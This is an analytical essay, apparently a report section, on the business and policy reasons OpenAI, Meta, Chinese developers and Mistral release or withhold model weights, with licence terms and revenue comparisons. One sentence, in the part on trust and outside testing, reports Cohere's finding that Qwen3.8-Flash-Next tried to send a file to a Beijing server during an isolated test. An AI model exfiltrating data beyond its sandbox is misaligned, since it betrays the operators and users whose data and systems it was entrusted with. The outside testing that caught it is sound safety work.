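That product was an API for GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI opened the API to its first users in June 2020 and did not publish the weights.

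In a Q&A, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to its models through an API instead of publishing them. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Small businesses would find an API easier to use because the models were very expensive to run. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of an API, but could not change who had access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

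The point about small businesses is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold weights, since a company can offer an API and also release the weights, as Moonshot does today. The remaining reasons are money and safety, and OpenAI openly acknowledged both. In September 2020, Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which would have been worth much less if anyone could download the model.

Later events help distinguish the two motives. In 2019, OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after outsiders built an equivalent. In July 2022, a research collaboration called BigScience published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, but OpenAI still kept GPT-3's weights private. The comparison isn't exact, because BLOOM was weaker than GPT-3 at many tasks. But the most obvious difference between the two cases is that OpenAI had paying customers by 2022.

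### A plan to discourage competitors

Documents from *Musk v. Altman*, the trial that resulted from Musk's complaints, include an email about open weights that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent to the board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release (reproduced in Willison 2026). Altman wanted to publish a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on home computers, and to do it before Stability AI, the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

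Text messages from the same year contain a similar idea. Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source plans did not go far enough to hurt Stability, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai*, a selection of the trial evidence. Mira Murati, who led OpenAI's technical work, wanted to get its technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition in the long run.

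The profit inequality does not include this motive. Even a company with no complements to sell can gain by publishing a model if that takes customers or investors away from a rival.

Altman's email is better evidence of motive than a press release, because he was writing to his own board. It also weakens the safety explanation for keeping GPT-3 private. By October 2022 he was willing to give everyone a model about as capable as GPT-3, and in the part of the email that Willison reproduces, he discusses only competition. He may have discussed safety with the board at other times. OpenAI didn't publish such a model, however. It launched ChatGPT at the end of November and was soon earning far more from selling access than before.

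### gpt-oss

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. Eleven days later, Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority, as Willison records.

OpenAI soon made this a higher priority, and by the start of April it had promised its first open language model since GPT-2. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), chief operating officer Brad Lightcap attributed the decision to demand from start-ups and developers, who had told the company that they wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data. In July, OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open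 models*.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one runs on a single Nvidia data-centre chip and performs about as well as o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI was selling at the time. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a laptop (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). OpenAI finished training both models with much the same process it had used for o4-mini, so they gained some of the benefit of its work on closed models. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model.

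Fortune (2025) reports that Altman said he wanted to get AI to as many people as possible. Journalists mostly saw the release as a response to rivals. The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) describes it as a challenge to American and Chinese competitors by a company under pressure to return to the spirit of its non-profit origins.

OpenAI released model weights in August 2025 even though it had more access revenue to protect than ever. Little of that revenue depended on models at the level of those it released. OpenAI had been selling o4-mini for 111 days. Vercel found that use of old models halved every six weeks in 2026. If customers left old models as fast in 2025, o4-mini had already had about 84% of its lifetime use. Anyone who wanted a free reasoning model could also download R1. OpenAI was therefore giving up very little, and it gained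 a model to offer customers who insisted on running one themselves.

Chinese competition explains the timing of OpenAI's release better than revenue does, since the company's revenue had been growing for years without leading to a release. Security concerns seem to have affected the release date but not the decision to release. They may also have affected which model OpenAI was willing to publish, but its wish to keep selling GPT-5 would have affected that choice too.

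OpenAI has published a few more weights since then. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models fine-tuned to check content against a written policy. Its leading models have stayed closed. OpenAI runs the language models on its list of releases for September and October 2026, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, for its customers.

### Meta gives Llama away

Meta's first widely used open model became open partly by accident. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers, who had to apply and could not use it commercially. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights where anybody could download them. Meta could no longer control who used the model, but it lost no sales because it wasn't selling LLaMA, and many developers started building on it. In July 2023, Meta published Llama 2 and let most companies use it commercially for free. It released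 Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was about as good as the best closed models on several benchmarks.

In a letter published with Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg came close to saying that how a developer makes money affects whether it releases model weights. He wrote that a key difference between Meta and closed developers was that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", and that publishing Llama therefore did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research.

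Zuckerberg also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way it depends on Apple, since Meta reaches many of its users through Apple's phones, on Apple's terms. He repeated the point in 2025 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, warning that a company selling an API can change it overnight and break the apps that rely on it. A free model that everyone improves would protect Meta from that risk.

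He also argued that Meta would give up only a limited lead by releasing any one model, because he expected competition to remain strong, according to a passage quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. He thought open models would be safer too, because governments and large institutions with more computing power could use the same models to keep bad actors in check.

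Chief executives rarely explain a release policy by their company's source of income. Zuckerberg's explanation fits what Meta did at the time, but it is incomplete. According to the court filing described earlier, Meta was taking a share of what some hosting companies earned from Llama, so it did sell access in a small way. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, yet it kept Gemini closed. Advertising income meant that Meta could afford to publish its models, but its motive for doing so came from something else, perhaps Zuckerberg's experience with Apple.

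### Meta starts charging

Zuckerberg had predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed many developers, and Meta delayed the largest version, Behemoth. Over the following months, Meta spent billions of dollars recruiting researchers and set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* contrasts this with his promises from a year earlier. On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg said his thinking hadn't changed much and that Meta had never published everything. But he said some models were becoming too big for most people to use, and he wondered whether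 sharing those would mainly help competitors.

Nothing had changed yet in how Meta earned its money. It first changed its stated policy, then its releases, and only then its business.

| Date | What Meta released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 (except Behemoth) | Published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Private |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, through a paid API | Private |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published |
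| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Private |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Private |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published |

Muse Spark was the new group's first model. Quartz (2026) reported in April that Meta had put it into its own chatbot, withheld the weights and said it hoped to open-source future versions. Meta also offered selected partners a private preview of an API, which *Life After Llama* interprets as an attempt to win business customers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

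In July, Meta opened the API to developers across the US. This was the first time it had charged businesses for access to one of its AI models, according to Quartz (2026). The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Meta also refused for the time being to offer the model through gateways such as OpenRouter, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted the model to spread. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*, written by Meta staff (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), presents the API as an answer to developers who had been asking for it since April. According to Quartz, Zuckerberg was also under pressure from Wall Street over the cost of Meta's data centres.

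These sums are tiny beside Meta's advertising revenue, which PPC Land puts at $59.36 billion in a single quarter. To earn 1% of that at Muse Spark's price for input tokens, Meta would have to sell about 475 trillion tokens a quarter. At its late-November rate, OpenRouter would take nearly two weeks to process that many. If access revenue explains why Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, it must be revenue that Meta hoped to earn later.

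That explanation is plausible because Meta has been developing ways to charge for the model, which companies don't usually do for a product they expect to give away. Meta showed the model to selected API customers in April and had a price list by July. It then added Muse Code, a subscription service for programmers. In August, Zuckerberg described plans for an auction in which people would bid for more computing than the free service provides.

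The safety explanation fits less well, even though Zuckerberg gave it first. Muse Spark was not especially dangerous. Meta's executives described it as built for speed rather than scale, and coding was one of its weaknesses. Six months later, Meta published a better version. Extra safety training may have made that version safer to release, but Meta could have done that training in April. In September, Alexandr Wang, who leads the new group, said that Meta had not yet had to pause any work over safety, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

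Falling behind explains Meta's hiring and its new group, but it doesn't obviously explain why Meta withheld the weights. Meta should have had more to gain from the attention and outside help that releasing them would bring, and less to lose, than when Llama 3.1 was near the top. The cost of training is a better explanation, because Meta was spending far more on AI than in 2024 and investors wanted a return. But this is hard to separate from expected revenue, since charging for the model is one way to get that return.

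### Meta publishes again

On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights that runs on a single graphics card. Alongside it, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg. He wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that "Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running".

This suggests that Meta had stopped publishing because it was rebuilding its AI work. That could explain why it released no new open models in late 2025, when it may have had nothing worth publishing, but not why it kept Muse Spark's weights private once the model was finished.

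Much of the essay is about the balance of power. Zuckerberg argues that many people with powerful AI will keep one another in check, and that the worst danger would come from labs that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also wants America and its allies to lead in open models. He believes foreign labs have an advantage because American labs face more restrictions on training data. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) treats this complaint as central to the announcement. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) notes that Chinese start-ups were by then ahead in open models, and that businesses worried about their AI bills were taking an interest. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to make a struggling AI strategy look different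 from those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg reasoned that Meta gave away little by publishing because competition was fierce. In 2026, however, he wrote that companies copy each other's innovations within months, and that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model. He was arguing against government rules that would delay American releases, but the same reasoning would lead a company to keep its newest weights private for a couple of months.

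On the day of the essay, Meta promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta first put Muse Spark 1.3 on sale and then, on 12 October, introduced Muse Wonder. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes that launch as an effort to compete more forcefully with those two companies. Meta published the promised version, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. It has 816 billion weights.

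In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote, "We want everyone to have access to the best models." At the time, it was selling access to two models better than Muse Spark Open. It offered Muse Wonder through the API and Muse Code, and the stronger Muse Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes plans to bring the models into the company's personal agent, first for paying subscribers, and to use them to develop specialized models for everyone else. Neither that announcement nor the press release, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, mentions publishing the weights, and Meta does not appear to have published them since.

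Meta still gave away a lot by releasing Muse Spark Open, because it accepted competition on a model that it had recently been selling alone. Rivals such as Fireworks and Together AI could sell the model from the first day, subject to its licence, and OpenRouter, which Meta had turned away in July, also carried it. However, Meta released it only after it had newer models to sell instead.

### One week in the summer of 2025

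Six days after Zuckerberg's cautious letter, OpenAI published weights for the first time in years by releasing gpt-oss, even though it earned most of its money from selling access to its models. Meta was becoming more closed despite earning almost nothing from access. Both companies faced the same Chinese competitors and the same government, so neither factor alone can explain why they moved in opposite directions.

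However, they were moving towards the same policy. By October 2026, each was selling its strongest model and giving away a weaker one. OpenAI had sold access since 2020, and Meta now did too, so what they sold had also become more alike. This is some of the better evidence that revenue from access affects release decisions, if that includes revenue a company only hopes to earn.

That proviso makes the claim harder to refute, because almost any company that withholds a model might hope to sell it one day. The explanation is therefore weak without signs of such hopes from before or around the time of the decision. OpenAI's licensing plan of July 2019 is one such sign. For Meta, there is the API preview of April 2026, but nothing as clear from July 2025, when Zuckerberg first announced the change.

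Two companies are too few to establish how a developer's way of making money affects whether it releases model weights. This section covers OpenAI and Meta because they changed their policies, while Anthropic and Google have always kept their strongest models closed and so offer no before and after to compare. Several things also changed together at Meta in 2025, including its staff, its spending and its confidence in Llama, so their effects can't be separated. Because Zuckerberg controls the company, its history may reveal more about him than about businesses that depend on advertising. The two cases also influenced each other. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because Meta and DeepSeek had published models, and Meta began to charge for models in a market that OpenAI had created.

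### Publishing the second-best model

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, described this convergence soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss. It called the new consensus "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". Google had already been doing something similar by releasing the weights of its small Gemma models while keeping its Gemini models closed.

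A company that sells access to its models can lose less revenue by publishing a weaker model than by publishing its strongest. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from its strongest model and $100 million from a weaker one. Publishing the weaker model might cost it $100 million: $80 million of that model's revenue, and $20 million because 2% of the stronger model's business moves to the free one. Publishing the stronger model would cost $400 million if that model lost 40% of its revenue, the share assumed for the API seller earlier.

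Suppose a rival has already published a model as good as the developer's weaker one. Customers willing to settle for a free model have already left, and the weaker model's revenue has probably fallen to about $20 million. Publishing it might cost the developer $15 million. In return, the developer gets goodwill and outside developers who know its tools, and it draws some attention away from the rival, as Altman hoped to do with Stability.

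Cost supports the same conclusion, because a company that has trained a strong model can make a weaker one cheaply. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models, then compressed the model to less than 20 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as distilled from Muse. Its licence lets anyone use it commercially. Muse Spark Open, by contrast, is a full-sized model that Meta had built to sell.

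Fear of misuse would also lead developers to release weights only for models that are less capable than the best closed ones. AI Frontiers, which opposes this practice, accepts that people understand the risks of older models better and that new models may pose unfamiliar ones. It reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models.

How the limit changes over time is more informative. A company that considers models of a certain ability too dangerous to publish should keep withholding them even after it has built something stronger, while a company protecting its sales should publish them once it has a better product. Both OpenAI and Meta have behaved more like a company protecting its sales. In October 2026, Meta gave away a model almost certainly stronger than anything it had in July 2025, when Zuckerberg called for caution. OpenAI published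 gpt-oss shortly before GPT-5 replaced the models that gpt-oss resembled.

This has a reasonable defence on safety grounds. Once a Chinese developer has published an equally strong model, one more adds little danger, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model already can. The limit on releases would then depend on the best free model instead of the company's own best model. These two limits are hard to tell apart while free models trail closed ones by only a few months.

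If the commercial explanation is mostly right, whether American companies release open models depends heavily on whether other companies do. OpenAI changed its mind after R1, and Meta returned to open weights when Chinese start-ups were leading. If those start-ups began to withhold their best weights, both companies would have less to gain and more to lose by publishing theirs, and free models might fall further behind closed ones. AI Frontiers warns that customers might then have to rent every capable model from a handful of firms.

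If Meta publishes the two Muse Wonder models after it starts selling a stronger one, it will be repeating what it did with Muse Spark. Publishing them while they are still its best models would be much stronger evidence that Meta means what it wrote about access for everyone. If Meta still refuses to publish them once free models are as good, protecting their sales will no longer explain the refusal well.

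## How Chinese developers and Mistral divide free from paid use

OpenAI and Meta give away a weaker model and sell a stronger one. Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral have also offered the same model free to most people while requiring some companies to pay. Their licences are better evidence of motive than their press releases, because every restriction puts off some users, so a developer probably adds one only where it expects to gain something.

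The table shows the main devices, roughly from the most generous to the least.

| Device | Wording or rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Anyone may "deal in the Software without restriction" if they keep the copyright notice | DeepSeek R1 (MIT licence) |
| Delay | The developer sells API access first and publishes the weights days later | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Attribution | Large products must "prominently display" the model's name | Kimi K2 |
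| User threshold | Above 100 million monthly users, "you shall request a license from us" | Older Qwen models |
| Limit on hosts | Hosts above $20 million a year "must enter into a separate agreement" | Kimi K3 |
| Revenue ceiling | A company with revenue above $20 million a month gets no rights at all | Mistral's Devstral 2 |
| Non-commercial licence | Only research and other non-commercial use is free | Mistral Large 2 |
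| API only | The developer publishes no weights | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max |

Apache 2.0, the other common permissive licence, also grants patent rights. Under either MIT or Apache 2.0, anyone, including Amazon, can host the model without paying its developer.

### Moonshot

In an early 2024 interview, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing the weights of a leading model would probably make no sense, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do it. Moonshot's main models were closed at the time. The company published its first open-weight flagship, Kimi K2, in July 2025.

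K2's licence, which AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces, is the MIT text with one added condition. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the name "Kimi K2" on its interface. A large company can therefore build on K2 without paying Moonshot, as long as it displays the name.

Moonshot found it hard to get even credit for Kimi K2.5. In March 2026, Cursor launched a coding model based on it without naming Kimi, and outsiders worked out where the model came from. Moonshot then said Cursor had permission through a commercial arrangement with Fireworks.

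Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares the K2 condition with the one that Moonshot added for K3 in July 2026. The new condition applies to companies in the business of "Model as a Service", which means letting others run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially.

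Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires an agreement only from companies that sell hosted access to the model and exceed a revenue limit. A bank with $50 billion in revenue can run K3 for its own staff and owes nothing. An accounting-software company can build a K3 feature into its program without an agreement, though it has to display the model's name if the program is big enough. A gateway that only passes requests to other hosts doesn't need an agreement either. A hosting company with $15 million in revenue can sell access to K3 without one, but Amazon can't, because the limit counts the whole group's revenue and not just what it earns from hosting models. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the limit "comically low" and points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

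Moonshot also exempts anyone who uses K3 through its own products or through "certified inference partners". Those users don't have to display the name, which gives the makers of large apps a small reason to avoid other hosts.

The agreements are meant to bring in money. Moonshot sought a 30% revenue share from cloud companies, similar to what it had discussed with other large customers, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* reports that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft had already announced a revenue-sharing deal in July.

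A fee based on revenue also limits how far a host can cut its price. If running K3 costs a host $2.10 per million tokens, it breaks even at $2.10 without a fee but at $3 with a 30% fee, because it keeps only 70 cents of each dollar. On the day Moonshot published K3, Willison found seven providers selling it through OpenRouter, most at exactly Moonshot's prices of $3 for input and $15 for output. Hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were charging very different prices within a day of its release. The licence may explain the difference, but few companies can run a model as large as K3, and new hosts may have started by copying the list price.

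### Alibaba

Alibaba has restricted its models in different ways for years. An older Qwen licence, also in AboutCode's database, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission. With Qwen3 in April 2025, Alibaba switched its open models to Apache 2.0 but kept selling its largest models, the Max line, only through its own services.

In the first half of 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of more of its models. Its list of releases on Qwen's GitHub page shows that it published a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights in February, but only models with 27 billion and 35 billion from the next generation, Qwen3.6. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the stronger Qwen3.6 models and Qwen3.7-Max were closed, and that Alibaba had begun charging for access to its programming tool, Qwen Code. According to AI Central, Alibaba also released two versions of its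 Wan video model under Apache 2.0, which collected more than 30 million downloads, and then offered the next three only as paid services.

Alibaba then changed direction. It began selling API access to Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, a week after Moonshot published K3, and promised the weights before it had settled on a licence, according to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). It published them on 12 August, making this the first Max model that anyone could download. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) explains that hosts need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in any twelve months, and so do companies that sell an "AI Work Assistant". Like Moonshot, Alibaba wanted a share of large hosts' revenue. Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights* describes this as a "freemium" strategy.

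Alibaba also sells a version with more features than the one it published. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version handles only text and always writes out its reasoning before it answers. Customers of Alibaba's own service can also send images, turn the reasoning off and use built-in tools. A rival host therefore can't offer quite the same product, however much it agrees to pay.

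Two days after releasing the large model, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, which has about a ninetieth as many weights. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* notes that it can run on consumer hardware or, once compressed, even on a laptop. Hosts would struggle to charge much for a model that customers can run at home, so Alibaba gave up little by letting hosts use it for free.

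Alibaba's terms don't depend only on a model's size, though. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which was out by October, has a main network of 125 billion weights and uses only 6 billion of them for each token, according to the cloud company Vultr. Yet its terms are stricter than those of the 2.4-trillion-weight model. Its licence, which a user posted on Qwen's Hugging Face page, requires every host and every maker of a work assistant to get permission before any commercial use, whatever their revenue. Hosts want to sell fast models that are cheap to run, which may be why Alibaba restricted this one more.

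The licence's definition of an AI Work Assistant covers products mainly for coding or office work, but not translation tools or shopping assistants. It gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. The definition also shows that Alibaba was reserving the businesses it is in, or at least those where it feared competition.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that the launch post promised open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models. The Max line was therefore open for only one generation, and Alibaba had also withheld flagship weights before that.

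It isn't obvious why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. In Habibi's economic model, a company withholds a model that is far ahead of the free ones, but Qwen4-Max doesn't have much of a lead. It came first on only four of the sixteen benchmarks Alibaba published. On a test of command-line work it scored 48.5, against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, whose weights were already public (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba may have wanted to hide the design, since it rebuilt three parts of the architecture for Qwen4, whereas Qwen3.8 was an enlarged version of a design it had already published. But the smaller Qwen4 models will probably reveal much of the new design.

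It seems more likely that Alibaba withheld the weights for a commercial reason. It sells Qwen4-Max for $1.50 per million input tokens, and an average task in its internal test cost $1.67, down from $4.43 with the model's predecessor. If Alibaba had released the weights, other clouds could have competed for the model's customers.

### DeepSeek and Zhipu

DeepSeek, by contrast, has loosened its terms. It released its 2024 models under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but listed forbidden purposes. In January 2025 it published R1 under the MIT licence, the same day it began selling API access to the model, and that March it moved V3 to the same terms. It also told customers they could use R1's output to train other models, which American developers' terms usually forbid. In June 2026, Alderson argued in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that terms were getting stricter across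 the industry, but named DeepSeek as an exception.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, was stricter at first. In 2023 it allowed only research use of its ChatGLM-6B model, then let companies use it commercially if they registered. It kept its strongest models closed through 2024. By mid-2025 it was publishing its flagships under the MIT license, and it released GLM-5 the same way in February 2026. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that people could download GLM-5.3 by 22 October.

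An MIT licence suits a company that earns most of its income from on-premises work, though it will suit Zhipu less well as its cloud business grows.

### Mistral

Mistral has tried almost every approach in the table. It published its first models under Apache 2.0 in 2023, then sold Mistral Large only as a service from February 2024. That July it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research and other non-commercial use. A company that wanted to run the model on its own machines for business had to buy a licence. These terms suited Mistral because it sells private installations, and the customers for those installations had to pay.

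In January 2025, Mistral said it would gradually stop using this research licence for its general-purpose models and return to Apache. In May it sold a general-purpose model, Medium 3, without publishing the weights, but in December it followed through by publishing Mistral Large 3 under Apache.

A week after Large 3, Mistral released Devstral 2, a model for programming. Mistral called its licence "modified MIT", but it gives no rights to companies with global revenue above $20 million a month, which have to pay to use the model. Moonshot had used the same figure in K2's licence to decide which companies had to display the model's name. Programming is one of the main uses of AI that companies spend money on, so the two releases suggest that Mistral chose to charge where customers spend the most.

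### From big apps to hosts

Meta's Llama licences also used to have a user threshold. A company needed Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out. This affected only a handful of rivals, such as Google and ByteDance. Cloud companies could host Llama under the standard terms, but Meta had separate revenue-sharing deals with some of them.

Meta introduced the Muse Model License with Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Meta says the license has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", but hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue reportedly need a separate agreement. The K3 licence uses the same amount, while Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max uses $50 million.

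Meta and Alibaba therefore both switched from restricting companies with enormous numbers of users to restricting companies that sell access to the model. A threshold of 700 million users protects a social network from its rivals, while a threshold of $20 million for hosts protects income from an API. Meta began charging for its API only in July 2026, and the licence is some evidence that Meta expects this income to matter.

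These clauses depend on hosts obeying them, and they are harder to enforce because it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. Amazon or Microsoft will probably sign anyway, to avoid a dispute and get early access to the next model, but a small host in another country may not.

### Why a company that sells access publishes at all

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." About a year later, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. A cloud company's decision to release weights is easier to explain than Moonshot's, because Moonshot mostly sells access to its models.

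Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, wrote in a blog post after K2's release that the first reason for publishing the weights was to make a name, and that a closed K2 would have attracted far less discussion. Wong also mentioned help from outsiders, who within a day of the release had adapted K2 to run on Apple computers and made compressed versions. Moonshot's page for K3 gives a more idealistic reason, "making frontier intelligence openly available for research, deployment, and further innovation", but that fits less well with a licence that charges the companies best able to deploy the model.

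Reach matters most abroad, where Chinese developers started with few customers and no sales staff. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models. Far fewer people than that use them, since one company's servers may download the same file many times, but the count suggests Qwen has spread well beyond Alibaba's own customers.

Publishing weights also helps with trust. A European hospital that won't send patient records to a server in China can run Qwen on its own machines. Outsiders can test the weights too, although this doesn't always help the developer. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere could not have run that test on its own machines with a closed model.

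US export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, and the resulting shortage of computing power reduces how much revenue they lose by publishing weights. *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that demand for K2.5 soon used up the capacity of Moonshot's API. Some companies offered to commit tens of millions of dollars, or to pay in advance, for priority. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) reports that demand surged again within 48 hours of K3's launch.

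This changes the inequality from the economic models. A developer that can't serve a customer loses nothing when another host does, and with a 30% share it gains. Suppose a customer wants to spend $1 million on K3 and Moonshot has no free chips. If nobody else can host the model, Moonshot earns nothing. If Microsoft hosts it and pays 30%, Moonshot earns $300,000. If Moonshot had the chips and running them cost $500,000, it would make a $500,000 profit by serving the customer itself. The argument for publishing should therefore weaken as chips become easier to get.

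DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave different reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Liang argued that a closed model gives only temporary protection against competitors, and that a company's real advantage is a team that keeps learning. In Liang's view, a company loses little by publishing its work, and engineers take pride in seeing others follow it, which helps the company attract talented people. Liang described open source as more cultural than commercial. DeepSeek could act on this view because its parent was a profitable hedge fund, and it has done so more consistently than the other developers.

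Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google lets phone makers use Android for free and earns money from the services on it, and Alibaba hoped to do the same with its cloud. In March 2026, a US congressional commission on China took a less favourable view of free models, describing them, according to AI Central, as a way to draw developers in and then tie them to Chinese cloud services. The K3 and Qwen3.8 licences suggest that releasing free models isn't enough to bring in cloud customers. If it reliably brought customers to Alibaba's cloud, the company would have less need to charge other clouds for hosting its models.

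The Chinese government also encourages developers to publish model weights. According to RedMonk, it helps subsidize Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, partly through an $8 billion national AI fund, and open-weight models are part of its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. State support could explain why so many Chinese developers publish weights, but not why their terms differ so much.

### China's draft export controls

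That encouragement now has limits. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to putting a model with restricted technology on machines overseas. They would not cover foreigners' use of the same model through an API, website or app.

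The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. The commerce ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. The list of banned exports would include core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), and technology for generating malicious code, according to EconoTimes.

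The exemption for public technology would apply to a new model only after its developer publishes it. If the model contains restricted technology, the developer would presumably need approval before first uploading the weights.

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, while the ministries consider the final rules. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models and license them overseas, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Since the draft did not stop these releases, it is a weak explanation for why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed twelve days after Moonshot's release. Alibaba could still have expected stricter treatment, since Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance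 and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

The draft gives every Chinese developer a new reason to prefer selling access, because publishing weights might require an export licence and offering an API does not. If more Chinese flagship models stay closed in 2027, it will be harder to tell whether the reason is commercial or legal.

### Do terms tighten as income grows?

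If developers restrict their models to protect access revenue, their terms should get stricter as that revenue grows. The table compares each developer's terms with what is known about its income.

| Developer | Change in terms | Income | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Attribution (2025), then agreements for large hosts (2026) | Annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2026 to $300 million in June | Stricter |
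| Alibaba | Max line closed, opened with limits (August 2026), then closed again (November 2026) | Income from its own models unknown | Looser, then stricter |
| DeepSeek | Its own licence (2024), then MIT (2025) | Unknown | Looser |
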